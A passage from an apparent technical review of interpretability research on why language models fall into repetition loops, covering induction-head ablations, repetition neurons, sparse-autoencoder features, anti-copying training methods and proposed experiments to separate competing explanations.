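| 100 | 0.000224 | −0.000002 |

Removing 100 heads had a larger effect than removing 50, so removing only 20 would have left a good deal of copying in place. Across all four models, removing induction heads reduced these probabilities more than removing random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons. The three exceptions came from removing only one or ten heads.

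These prompts also resemble the earlier example, where "But" recurs with several different continuations. Each continuation has a tiny probability because the total is split among so many. Random tokens exaggerate this effect, since real text usually favours some continuations over others.

Some copying may also use a different mechanism. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separates heads that copy the next token from heads that copy whole words or concepts. The researchers distinguish them by inserting a head's output into a new text. A token-copying head makes the next copied token more likely, while a concept-copying head also makes the token after that more likely, which suggests that it carries the whole word. If only the token-copying heads were removed, the concept-copying heads could plausibly keep the model repeating the same point in slightly different words. Statement loops in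 reasoning models look like this in their early stages.

The rest of the network can also compensate for a missing head, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda traced some of it to layer normalisation, a step that rescales a model's internal activity to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks that activity from 10 to 8, the rescaling makes every other contribution 25% larger. They estimate that this explains perhaps 30% of the self-repair in heads' direct effects. Another part comes from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components have written, and that have less to erase when the head is gone.

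Copy suppression could produce a similar effect. When an experimenter removes some of the copying heads, a suppressing head like the one in GPT-2 Small becomes less active, so it suppresses the remaining copying less. The loop may then continue even though the removed heads had contributed a lot to it.

If ablation eliminates nearly all copying of random sequences and natural loops still continue as before, that result counts against the copying hypothesis, because spare induction heads are no longer a convincing explanation for the loops. Experimenters have seldom checked both random-sequence copying and natural loops in the same model.

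### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would start with a model that often loops after ordinary prompts, such as Pythia-1.4B. Researchers would run it under greedy decoding without any ablation and record where each loop begins. *FOCUS & RePAIR* provides suitable definitions: it measures how much of an output a single short sequence takes up, and it places the onset at the earliest position where that sequence begins repeating without a break. The sequence length would need to be greater for longer cycles.

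The researchers could then choose heads by a standard induction score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) measures each head's prefix matching on a sequence of 1,000 common tokens, repeated once. It draws its control heads at random from outside the top 300 to avoid using weaker induction heads as controls. A cutoff of 300 would be too high for a small model.

High-scoring induction heads may also do other work. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) ("looping" here means reusing the same layers) therefore first sets aside the top 2% of function-vector heads, which carry information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Leaving these heads on would make it easier to attribute any change to the loss of copying.

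The control heads should match the induction heads in number and layer, and removing at least one set of controls should harm the model as much as removing the induction heads does. For instance, if removing the induction heads raises the model's average loss on ordinary text by 0.2, researchers could look for other heads whose removal raises it by the same amount. They should run the test with both zero and mean ablation to check that the result doesn't depend on the method.

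Before looking at loops, researchers would have to check that the ablation had worked, by measuring how well the model still copies random sequences. If removing single heads leaves too much copying in place, they could instead delete a two-dimensional part of the model's internal activity that Richard Wang identified. Deleting it destroyed 82% to 96% of induction in six models. Because this part is so widely used, deleting it could easily cause other damage, so this test would also need a random control.

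The timing of the ablation matters most. In one condition, the heads would be off from the first generated token. In another, they would stay on until the model had completed two cycles and then go off. Researchers would count the outputs that repeat a sentence at least once separately from those that loop to the length limit. The loop rate alone can't separate the strong and weak copying claims, because both predict that it will fall. The table uses invented numbers to show how the results might differ:

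| Result with | Outputs with at least one repeat, heads off from the start | Outputs that loop to the limit, heads off from the start | Running loops that continue, heads off after two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads removed | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Induction heads removed, if they start and sustain loops | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Induction heads removed, if they only sustain loops | 60% | 10% | 20% |
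| Induction heads removed, if independent components cause loops | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Induction heads removed, if loops are a fallback | 75% | 65% | 90% |

With 1,000 outputs per condition, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about five percentage points, so effects of this size would be easy to detect.

Any disturbance near the onset of a loop can prevent it. To avoid this problem, researchers could take the text of a natural loop up to the token where the first repeat begins, then run the model on it with and without its induction heads. Because the text is fixed, an accidental change to an earlier word can't affect the result. They would compare the logit of the repeating token with the highest logit among the other tokens. If the repeating token's logit is 1.5 higher with the heads and 0.5 lower without them, the repeat at that step depended on the heads. If it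 is higher in both runs, the repeat didn't depend on them.

The software used to run the models can also distort such a comparison. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of a different behaviour, ran Llama-3.1-8B through code that lets researchers intervene on its internal activity. The model fell into repetition loops in 13% of episodes, compared with under 1% when a standard engine ran the same weights. The higher rate appeared with and without the ablation, and a Qwen model showed no such effect. An experimenter who compared an ablated model in one program with an intact model in the other could mistake that difference for an effect of the heads, so both models have to run through the same code.

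If loops persisted after all of this as often as after the same changes to random heads, that would be evidence against both copying claims, but it would fit dedicated components and entrainment about equally well. Removing repetition neurons along with the heads, or training a model from the start not to copy, could help distinguish between those two explanations.

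## Whether repetition neurons and features are a separate cause

If a loop continues after an experimenter removes the induction heads, neurons that respond to repetition might be sustaining it. But even if such neurons affect loops, they may not be a separate cause, because they may depend on the induction heads.

### How heads and neurons could be connected

Induction heads and repetition neurons may work in a chain, where the heads detect that the text is repeating and activate the neurons, which then make the model continue the loop. Or they may work in parallel, each independently pushing the model to continue. It's also possible that the neurons sustain loops without any contribution from induction heads. The neurons would then have to get their information about the earlier text from other attention heads.

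The table shows what each arrangement predicts if the removal is complete and no other component compensates for it.

| Test | Chain | Parallel | Neurons without induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the heads | Loops stop | Loops weaken | Loops continue |
| Remove the neurons | Loops stop | Loops weaken | Loops stop |
| Remove both | No worse than removing either | Worse than removing either | No worse than removing the neurons |
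| Record the neurons with the heads off | Activity falls to its normal level | Activity stays high | Activity stays high |

Recording the neurons' activity is the most direct test, but the model has to process the same repetitive text with and without its induction heads. If it generated its own text and removing the heads ended the loop, the neurons would become less active simply because the text had stopped repeating.

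### Neurons that respond to repetition

Hiraoka and Inui, in *Repetition Neurons*, had each of four models continue from ten randomly sampled tokens. From each model they kept 1,000 texts with natural loops, in which the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They placed the onset where the sequence began for the second time and gave each neuron n a score:

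Δ(n) = average activity in the 30 tokens from the onset − average activity in the 30 tokens before it.

Hiraoka and Inui called the highest-scoring neurons repetition neurons. Only a few neurons had very high scores. In Gemma-2B, the four highest-scoring neurons became more active as the repetition continued. The last layer held the most repetition neurons in every model, with a smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect repetition and the last-layer neurons make the model reproduce it.

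A high score doesn't show whether a neuron causes repetition or is a consequence of it. Once a sequence starts to repeat, an induction head can already copy from its first appearance, so neurons that only respond to the head's output would also score highly.

To test what the neurons do, the researchers took 100 new looping texts per model and set the neurons' activity to zero from the onset. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than switching off random neurons. The effect was weaker in Gemma-7B than in Gemma-2B.

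Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. Their result doesn't establish this, because the share of loops that an ablation prevents isn't necessarily the share that the neurons cause. If heads and neurons could each sustain a loop alone, removing the neurons would prevent no loops, even though they contributed to all of them.

Switching the neurons on had the opposite effect. The researchers took texts that did not repeat and added 1.0 to the activity of each chosen neuron from the 51st token onward, and many of the texts became repetitive. Boosting random neurons also made many texts repetitive, although fewer, so some of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to repetition.

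One example suggests the neurons work with copying heads. Gemma-2B was writing about stainless steel sink drains when the researchers switched on its repetition neurons. It finished its sentence and then copied sentences it had written before the intervention. A constant boost to a fixed set of neurons can't specify the wording of a particular sentence, so other components must have retrieved it. The neurons may have strengthened copying heads in later layers. If so, the influence ran from neurons to heads, the reverse of the chain.

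### Why sharing a layer settles little

Hiraoka and Inui compared where repetition neurons and two kinds of attention head occur across the layers of three English models. They counted a head as an induction head if more than half its attention during repetition went to the tokens that should come next, and as a "self-finding" head if more than half went to earlier copies of the current token.

In Gemma-2B, the repetition neurons and induction heads peaked in two of the same layers, and the self-finding heads also peaked in one of these. But the largest group of induction heads was in layer 14 of 18, while the largest group of repetition neurons was in layer 18. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, the peaks of the neurons and induction heads did not clearly match, although some of the neurons' early peaks matched those of the self-finding heads.

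A head can activate neurons in later layers, so a head in layer 14 could activate a neuron in layer 18. The layer mismatch in Gemma-2B is therefore consistent with a chain from heads to neurons. In Pythia, a head can't activate neurons in its own layer during the same step, because each layer's attention and MLP blocks work from the same input.

A shared layer doesn't show a connection either, because two components can respond to the same repetition without exchanging information. Only neurons in layers before the first induction heads would count clearly against a chain from induction heads to repetition neurons, because a later head can't affect an earlier neuron during the same step. The early neurons that line up with self-finding heads might be in such layers, but they could still pass information to induction heads in later layers.

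### Removing heads and neurons together

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui come closest to testing the arrangements directly in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (July 2025). They selected repetition neurons by the same activity difference and removed 250 at a time from the first, middle or last fifth of Llama-3.1-8B's layers. In separate tests, they removed induction heads alone, then heads and neurons together.

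Most of these tests measure how well the model labels patterned items, not whether it loops. The correct label is "Foo" for a pattern and "Bar" for a random item. The table shows how each removal changed recall, the share of patterned items that the model labels correctly.

| Pattern | Early neurons | Middle neurons | Late neurons | Top 3% of induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters (XHXH) | −0.007 | −0.038 | −0.434 | −0.767 |
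| Recursion (VDDD) | −0.006 | −0.022 | −0.559 | −0.771 |
| Mirrored letters (XBVBX) | 0.005 | −0.070 | −0.680 | −0.754 |
| Fruit, then animal | −0.010 | −0.015 | −0.380 | −0.531 |
| Vegetable, then vehicle | −0.017 | −0.052 | −0.593 | −0.632 |

It is unclear how many heads were removed to produce these falls. In the paper's text, the losses of about 75% come from removing three heads, but its tables list the same losses under 3% of heads, which would be 31. The paper also describes its prefix-matching score both as attention to the token that should come next and as attention to the previous copy of the current token. The second measure would pick out self-finding heads instead of induction heads. This may only be loose wording, but the difference matters for separating induction heads from other sources of information.

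Recall on patterned items can also be misleading on its own. Removing the top 1% of heads lowered it by only 0.025 for repeated letters, but recall on the random strings fell by 0.444. Since the test contained equal numbers of both, overall accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points. Removing 3% of heads lowered patterned recall by 0.767 and raised recall on random strings by 0.145, so accuracy fell by about 31 points. The model had shifted towards answering "Foo" after the smaller removal and "Bar" after the larger one, so part of the 0.767 drop reflects a change in which label it tends to give.

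Removing both the top 3% of induction heads and 250 late neurons cut recall on patterned items by more than 90% in three of the five tasks, and by up to 96% in some settings. Doan and colleagues infer that the heads detect repetition and then activate the neurons.

The result doesn't establish that order. If the heads affected the output only through these neurons, and the researchers had completely removed one group, removing the other as well should have made no difference. The extra damage fits better with each group making its own contribution.

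A chain could still produce it if each removal blocked only part of the signal. If recall on repeated letters starts near 1, removing the heads leaves about 0.23 and removing the late neurons leaves about 0.57. If these fractions multiply, removing both leaves 0.23 × 0.57, or about 0.13, which is a loss of 87%. The same calculation gives losses of about 90% for recursion and 92% for mirrored letters. If the losses add instead, as they might in a parallel arrangement, recall on all three tasks falls to zero. Recall doesn't have to follow either rule exactly, so losses of just over 90% don't show which arrangement is right.

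In the 100 texts where the model had looped, the researchers ablated the heads and neurons only separately. Ablating late repetition neurons from the onset of the loop cut repetition by up to 40%. Ablating the middle neurons also reduced repetition, although it had hardly affected pattern recognition in the labelling task. The result of ablating heads and neurons together in that task may therefore not carry over to loops.

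Removing the late neurons may affect loops partly because it damages the model in general. When Llama-3.1-8B translated from Czech to English without examples, removing the late neurons lowered its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, by 12.0 points, compared with 0.8 for the middle neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, removing the late neurons slightly raised the score.

The researchers also did not record the neurons' activity while the heads were off. They acknowledge that they inferred what the neurons do only from changes in performance, and they suggest tracing activity as a further check.

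### Neurons that respond to induction heads

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) includes that measurement, but for neurons selected for a different reason. The researchers were studying "entropy neurons", which change a model's confidence without much changing its ranking of the candidate tokens. They gave GPT-2 Small 100-token sequences from web text, each repeated once, and tracked six of these neurons in the last layer.

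One neuron, number 2378, became much more active during the second copy, reaching about 9. When the researchers forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token, the usual attention sink, the neuron's activity fell to about 4. When they disabled three induction heads this way, it fell close to its level during the first copy. Disabling heads in the same layers that scored low on prefix matching had little effect.

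In a further test, the researchers replaced the strongest head's output with its average output during repeated text, instead of disabling the head. This removes information about which token to copy but keeps what the head's outputs have in common across repeated tokens. The neuron's activity stayed at about 8, so it appears to respond mainly to a general signal that repetition is under way.

The induction heads probably affect the repetition neurons indirectly. For five of the six neurons, the heads did not contribute strongly to the neuron's input, and their direct contribution often reduced its activity. Another head in the last layer and the MLP blocks in the three layers before it had strong direct effects, so they may relay the induction heads' signal and reverse its direction. A search for direct connections alone could therefore miss an indirect effect.

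These results show that induction heads can activate neurons during repetition, but neuron 2378 makes the model less certain when it copies, which may limit the harm from copying in the wrong place. When the researchers held the neuron at its level from the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70% during the second copy, and by up to 20% in ordinary text that happened to repeat a six-token phrase.

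It does this through layer normalisation. The neuron increases the overall size of the model's internal activity but has almost no direct effect on the logits. Normalisation then scales everything back down, including the evidence for the repeated token. The logits move closer together, but their order barely changes. Greedy decoding would therefore usually choose the same token with or without this neuron, while sampling would be more likely to leave the loop when the neuron is active.

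A neuron like this could score highly on Δ(n) because it becomes more active once text repeats. In GPT-2 Small and LLaMA-2 7B, entropy neurons were among the last-layer neurons that changed most during repetition. The neurons that Hiraoka and Inui found can't all be of this kind, since switching them off reduced greedy repetition. But a high score alone doesn't show whether a neuron promotes a loop, opposes it or has no effect on it.

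Researchers could test for the chain in loops by adding a restoration step to this method. They would run a model on the text of a natural loop with its induction heads turned off and check whether the repetition neurons became less active. They would then restore the neurons' normal activity, with the heads still off, and measure how much of the repeated token's logit returned. If the heads act through the neurons, most of it should return. If the heads and neurons act in parallel, the neurons would have stayed active anyway, so restoring their activity would change little.

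### Features that make a model repeat

A sparse-autoencoder feature combines the activity of many neurons or attention heads, so it may pick up a repetition signal that no single neuron carries. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They chose layers by measuring how much each one favoured a repeated word on eight prompts that already contained repetition. Then they steered the features in those layers one at a time, by adding each feature's direction to the model's activity as it answered questions. They counted a feature as a repetition feature if the answers scored at least 0.4 for repetition.

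Their score is roughly the share of words in an answer that occur more than once. Like the count of reused words in the GPT-2 ablation experiment, it doesn't require a repeated sequence. If every occurrence counts equally, "The cat and the dog and the bird" would score 5/8, or about 0.63, well above the threshold.

Most of the features have labels unrelated to repetition, such as people's names, dates, mathematical symbols, *Game of Thrones*, craft beer and Wi-Fi. The lists of features also depended heavily on the questions. Of 31 different features in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, only two appeared for all three sets of questions, and both have labels about names. A general mechanism for repetition should not depend so much on what the user asks.

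Amplifying a feature for a topic can make a model repeat words about that topic. In one answer, after the researchers amplified a Gemma feature for durations and periods of time, the model responded to a physics question by writing "period" over and over, followed by "span", "time" and "duration". The intervention probably favoured a few related words so strongly that other words became very unlikely. Amplifying another feature, labelled as relating to the names of people and places, made a model repeat the whole question about whether an object can travel a negative distance. That looks more like copying, and suggests that the label describes the feature poorly.

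Activating all the repetition features in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small raised the average score on questions that ask for lists from 0.37 to 0.72. Activating the same number of other features left it at 0.37. But the researchers had selected the repetition features because steering them raised this score on the same sets of questions, so the selection explains much of the difference.

Turning the features down gives better evidence about ordinary repetition. In the same layer, this lowered the score from 0.37 to 0.19 on the list questions, but only from 0.25 to 0.23 on academic questions and from 0.18 to 0.17 on general ones. In Llama's layer 24, the score on the list questions fell from 0.28 to 0.19. The features seem to contribute to repetition when a model already tends to repeat itself.

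Turning down the repetition features reduced repetition but did not give GPT-2 Small the knowledge it lacked. When asked for famous English songs, the model originally listed "The Godfather" several times. With the features turned down, its lists were more varied, but one included "Gone With the Wind" by Eminem, dated 1975–76. This resembles the trade-off that Ivgi and colleagues found between repeated and invented answers.

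Yao and colleagues did not trace the features' inputs to attention heads. They identified layers by how much they affected the output, which can't show where the information came from. Induction heads could activate some of these features during a real loop, and other features might not contribute to a loop at all.

### Inducing a loop and causing one

Steering can raise a component's activity far above its usual level. Suppose a feature for durations normally stays near zero during loops, and the model starts repeating itself when an experimenter sets the feature to 20. This shows that the model can loop when the feature is at 20, but the feature doesn't explain any loops that happen while it stays near zero. For a component to cause ordinary loops, it would have to be active during them, and resetting it to the level it usually has outside loops would have to weaken them.

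Different ways of making a model repeat can also produce different internal signals. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) studied attacks that force models into long repetitive outputs. The signals associated with these attacks were strongest in layers 0 to 3, in both the attention and MLP components. In the harmless comparison texts, the corresponding signals were in layers 9 to 18. Suppressing the whole attention contribution gave a better balance between reducing repetition and preserving normal performance than suppressing single heads did, so no single head seemed to carry the signal at that depth. These findings may be more relevant to how the attacks work than to why models loop on ordinary prompts.

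*Qwen-Scope* (2026) has more direct evidence about natural loops because it selected features using endless repetition that a Qwen model had produced spontaneously. In an example from Qwen3-8B, a repetition feature rose sharply around the time repetition began and stayed high. It stayed near zero in an answer that did not repeat. Amplifying such features increased repetition in texts that had none, and suppressing them in samples prone to repetition reduced repetition below its usual level.

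This is good evidence that the features contribute to loops, but it doesn't show whether they depend on induction heads. The researchers initially assumed that endless loops and normal repetition would involve different features, but they describe these features as representing more than endless repetition. A feature that responds to both kinds of repetition could easily receive its signal from induction heads, which also respond to both. One could test this by disabling Qwen3-8B's induction heads and recording the features while the model processes loops it generated earlier.

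## Looping in models with weak, absent or unformed copying circuits

Removing heads from a trained model always leaves some doubt, because the removal can disrupt other components, and those components can also compensate for the missing heads. Researchers can avoid both problems by studying models that never learned to copy well, haven't yet formed induction heads, or have no attention heads at all. If such a model loops, induction heads can't be necessary for that kind of loop.

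### Training on more and less repetitive text

For *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li and colleagues took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, legal documents and medical papers. They sorted the texts in each collection by how repetitive they were, split the collection into six parts of equal word count, and trained a separate 12-layer GPT-2 model on each part. The models then continued test texts by greedy decoding.

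The researchers measured repetition by counting pairs of adjacent tokens:

repetition = 1 − (number of different pairs / total number of pairs).

An output of 128 tokens contains 127 pairs. If it only repeats the seven-token museum sentence, it has seven distinct pairs and scores 94%.

In all five collections, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. They repeated pairs more than ten times as often as their training text did. Repetitive text gives a model more practice at copying, so this fits the copying hypothesis. But sorting text by repetitiveness also separates different kinds of writing, and a model trained mostly on formulaic articles would learn formulaic phrasing whichever components it used.

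Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, on Wikipedia text in the same format, and on a mixture of the two. They then tested it on other Wikipedia text:

| Fine-tuning data | Repeated pairs in the data | Repeated pairs in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia | 10.3% | 54.1% |

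Fine-tuning on Alpaca cut repetition by more than two thirds, although it probably left the model's induction heads largely intact. A model can therefore repeat itself much less while its copying circuits still work. The drop may not be due to the low repetition in Alpaca, however, since the model might also have learned to give a short answer and stop.

Among OPT models, repetition fell steeply with size up to 6.7 billion parameters and only a little after that. Yan and colleagues found strong self-reinforcement in OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters, so weaker copying doesn't explain the drop. More likely, larger models repeat less because they have better alternatives to the first repeat.

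### Hiding repeated words during training

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues interfered with copying more directly. When a pair of tokens occurred more than once in a training text, they hid every occurrence from the attention heads with a probability of 0.6, making a new random selection for each layer. The model still had to predict the hidden tokens, and the researchers hid nothing when it generated text.

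Suppose the training text is "the cat sat on the cat sat". To predict the second "sat", an induction head attends to the first one. But "cat sat" is a repeated pair, so the method often hides the first "sat" and the head can't copy it. If the text ends in "the cat slept" instead, "cat sat" occurs only once and "sat" stays visible, even though copying it would be a mistake. The method therefore prevents copying in many of the cases where it would succeed, but not in those where it would fail.

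As a control, the researchers trained another model with the same number of tokens hidden at random. These are the results on Wikipedia text, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text:

| Training | Repeated pairs | Repeated four-token sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 32.6% | 22.0 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 22.7% | 23.5 |
| Repeated tokens hidden | 9.8% | 2.1% | 28.3 |
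| Human text, for comparison | 3.6% | 0.3% | – |

The method had similar effects on legal and web text. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model in this way also reduced repeated pairs from 54.3% to 11.4%.

The model with repeated tokens hidden repeated itself far less, even though it was the worst at predicting real text. These results are hard to explain if loops are only a fallback, because that model should have run out of good predictions more often and repeated itself more.

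A defender of the fallback account could argue that this model had learned as much as the others and had lost only the ability to predict repeated words. An experiment by Li and colleagues gives this some support. When they hid earlier mentions of a word from an ordinary GPT-2 model, words related to the topic of the text became noticeably less probable, while grammatical words and stock phrases hardly changed. But if the two models differ mainly in how well they use earlier mentions, then that use is what makes the ordinary model loop.

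The experiment therefore supports some form of copying as an explanation, but not induction heads specifically. The researchers hid tokens from every head in a layer, which would also deprive other heads of input, including those that attend to earlier copies of the current token, those that make any word already in the context more likely, and those that pass information to repetition neurons. The paper doesn't report prefix-matching scores or test how well the models copied random sequences, so we don't know how much induction itself had weakened.

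The same comparison included Xu and colleagues' penalty, which discourages a model from continuing artificially repeated sentences. It lowered repeated pairs only to 44.2%, possibly because artificial loops mainly teach a model what to do after several copies, while hiding repeated phrases in real text changes how readily it produces the first copy.

### Removing the reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) introduces HAPAX, a training method named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The model still reads ordinary text, but a token counts towards the training loss only if the pair it forms with the preceding token is new. In "the cat sat on the cat sat", the second "cat" and the second "sat" don't count.

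The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model this way and an ordinary model for comparison, both on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. HAPAX excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. A stricter version also excluded pairs that were only similar to earlier ones, which raised the share to 52.5%.

To test copying, Şahin and colleagues gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and the stricter version's was 89% lower. In a control model, excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model scored 93.7%, the control 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The gap later narrowed, so the HAPAX model seems to have regained some copying ability without being rewarded for it.

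The HAPAX model also had fewer induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

Those opposing heads follow from the training rule. A token counts toward the loss only if the pair it forms with the preceding token is new, so any token that followed the preceding token earlier is always a wrong answer, and the model is penalized for giving it much probability. A model that learned this rule perfectly would never write the same pair twice, so it could never loop. HAPAX therefore trains the model to avoid repetition as well as removing the reward for copying.

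### Whether HAPAX models loop

Şahin and colleagues had both models continue 100 passages of 20 tokens for up to 128 more tokens, and GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency. It rated 84% of the ordinary model's continuations as not fluent, and the HAPAX model did better. In the examples they examined, the researchers noticed that the ordinary model began repeating itself early, while the HAPAX model wrote more natural narratives. They did not report how often either model looped, and nobody else appears to have measured it.

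These observations fit the copying hypothesis, but fluency ratings don't measure how often a model loops, since a text can be incoherent without repeating anything. Counting loops directly would take little work because the researchers have released their checkpoints. Such a study would need to separate short cycles from long ones and test whether any remaining loops depend on the copying that the HAPAX model can still do.

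If HAPAX models looped as often as ordinary ones, that would be strong evidence against the copying hypothesis, because these models copy poorly and their training also discourages repetition. Rare looping would be harder to interpret, because it might result from the weak induction heads or from the learned avoidance of repeated pairs, which would work against any loop, whatever caused it.

Earlier versions of the experiment show how hard it is to train a model that can't copy. The researchers first penalized the attention pattern of induction heads. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still copied random sequences by attending one position away from the usual target. They also tried resetting any head that began to resemble an induction head. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced about three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. A low prefix-matching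 score therefore doesn't show that a model can't copy, so any study of loops in such a model also needs a copying test.

### When induction heads form

Instead of preventing induction heads from forming, researchers can look at models before they form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, worked out when that happens. They trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of web text and varied the batch size B (the number of texts in each training update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each text). Prefix-matching scores began to rise after about

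N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

training tokens. A model trained like Pythia, with about 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per update, should start to form induction heads after about 820 million tokens, or 390 updates. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values in models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

Models trained on texts of 16 tokens or fewer did not form induction heads. The heads also failed to form when Aoyama and colleagues selected the training texts so that only 30% contained a repeated pair. Above that level, more repetition made the heads stronger but didn't make them form significantly earlier. These results are firmer evidence than a correlation would be that repetition within a text leads models to develop induction heads.

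The models trained on the 30% selection would be useful for studying loops, because they can attend to earlier text but have no induction heads. Researchers could generate text from them and compare its loops with those from models trained on more repetitive selections. But a billion training tokens is very little, so both groups might loop simply because they are undertrained.

Repetition in training data can also damage induction heads. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that it harms these heads disproportionately, with the damage concentrated in a particular range of repetition frequency. They studied material that recurs over the course of training, whereas the pairs in the 2026 study recur within a single text. Repetitive training data can therefore strengthen or weaken a model's copying,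 depending on where the repetition occurs. If induction heads cause loops, models trained repeatedly on the same documents, within the damaging range, should loop less.

### Repetition before attention becomes useful

Models repeat themselves long before they have induction heads. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studied small transformers on tasks where learning stalls and then suddenly succeeds. In the main task, the model reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 if the sum is 17 or more. If the input begins 3, 5, 9, the output begins 3, 8, 14.

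The model had one layer with one attention head, so it couldn't contain the usual two-layer induction circuit. At the start of training, it rarely wrote the same number twice in a row. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its output numbers matched the next one. The repetition then declined as the head learned to attend to the right inputs. Both changes began before the model's accuracy suddenly improved.

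The repetition seems to occur because the model's internal states are too similar across output positions. Gopalani and Hu compared these states using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction, and found that it rose to about 0.95 early in training. When the states are nearly the same, the model tends to choose the same token at every position, so it can repeat itself without any component looking up earlier output.

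The researchers tested this explanation by changing the head's attention during training. When they multiplied its attention to the correct inputs by ten from the start, the similarity peaked at about 0.6, and the model repeated itself less and learned faster. When they reduced that attention to a fifth or a half, the repetition lasted longer. Starting with fully trained attention weights also avoided most of the repetition, but starting with a fully trained MLP block did not.

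Repetitive training data can't fully explain the effect either. In another task, the correct answers never contained the same number twice in a row, and the model didn't produce such repeats. But each of its answers still used only a few different numbers, far fewer than the correct answer did.

### Early checkpoints of large models

Gopalani and Hu found similar behaviour in real language models early in training. They had four Pythia models, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, write eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. Before training, the average similarity between internal states was between 0.4 and 0.65. Within a few training steps, it rose above 0.9 in all four models, and many answers consisted of one token repeated, such as a newline.

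By the formula for when induction heads form, they should begin to appear in Pythia only after about 390 updates. If so, this repetition starts before they do, which is consistent with Mahaut and Franzon's finding that natural repetition appears early in Pythia's training. A simple explanation is that the model has learned little except which tokens are common, so greedy decoding picks one of the most common tokens every time.

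In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. If each update contained 1,024 texts of 4,096 tokens, then by the same formula induction heads would start forming at about step 250, between the two checkpoints. This timing suggests that induction heads form as this early kind of repetition is ending, which also fits the ablation experiment in GPT-2 Small, where removing induction heads made a trained model reuse more words. But nobody checked whether the heads in OLMo-2 formed at that time, and a model learns many other things between those checkpoints.

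This evidence is limited because the researchers didn't report how many answers were repetitive, and eight tokens are too few to show a long cycle. A row of newlines also has a period of only one token, far shorter than the typical natural loop in Pythia-1.4B. To repeat a whole sentence, a model has to behave differently at each position in the cycle, which these early models can't do, so a fully trained transformer needs another mechanism for its long loops.

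### Recurrent networks

Mechanisms other than attention heads could also cause repetition loops. A recurrent network has no attention heads. It reads one token at a time and updates its state, a fixed-length list of numbers that has to hold everything the network will use later.

Recurrent neural networks looped before the transformer appeared in 2017. For his 2015 essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Andrej Karpathy trained one to write like the essayist Paul Graham, one character at a time. When he set the temperature close to zero, which is almost the same as greedy decoding, it repeated "is that they were all the same thing that was a startup" over and over.

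That loop repeats every 56 characters, counting spaces. As in the crater sentence, one word ("that") is followed by two different words, so the network must have used more than the latest word. This example shows that a network can repeat a long phrase exactly without induction heads, though it can't show how often such loops occur.

The network may have looped without looking up and copying earlier text. Its next state depends only on its current state and the character it has just written, so if the state returns to the same value after 56 characters, the network will write the same 56 characters again under greedy decoding. The return doesn't have to be exact, as long as small differences shrink from one cycle to the next.

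A transformer can't easily loop in this way, because the text it can attend to keeps growing until it fills the context window. It can still settle into a cycle, but only if it keeps predicting the same sequence of tokens as that text grows. Karpathy's example therefore shows that long loops are possible without induction heads, but it doesn't show that a transformer can produce them without copying.

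Recurrent models can also learn to copy by storing earlier text in their state and retrieving it when a token recurs. The state's fixed size limits how much they can store, but a loop requires very little storage. Specifying a 25-token loop from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 25 × 15.6 = 390 bits, and even a small state contains hundreds of numbers.

Newer designs with a fixed-size state include RWKV, a recurrent network, and Mamba, a state-space model whose update rule depends on the token it is reading. The fixed-point census cites a 2025 comparison of induction circuits in Pythia and Mamba by Wang and colleagues (not the group behind "induction head toxicity"), which found the two architectures substantially similar. So although Mamba has no ordinary attention heads, induction may still be involved when it loops.

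### Different models trained on the same text

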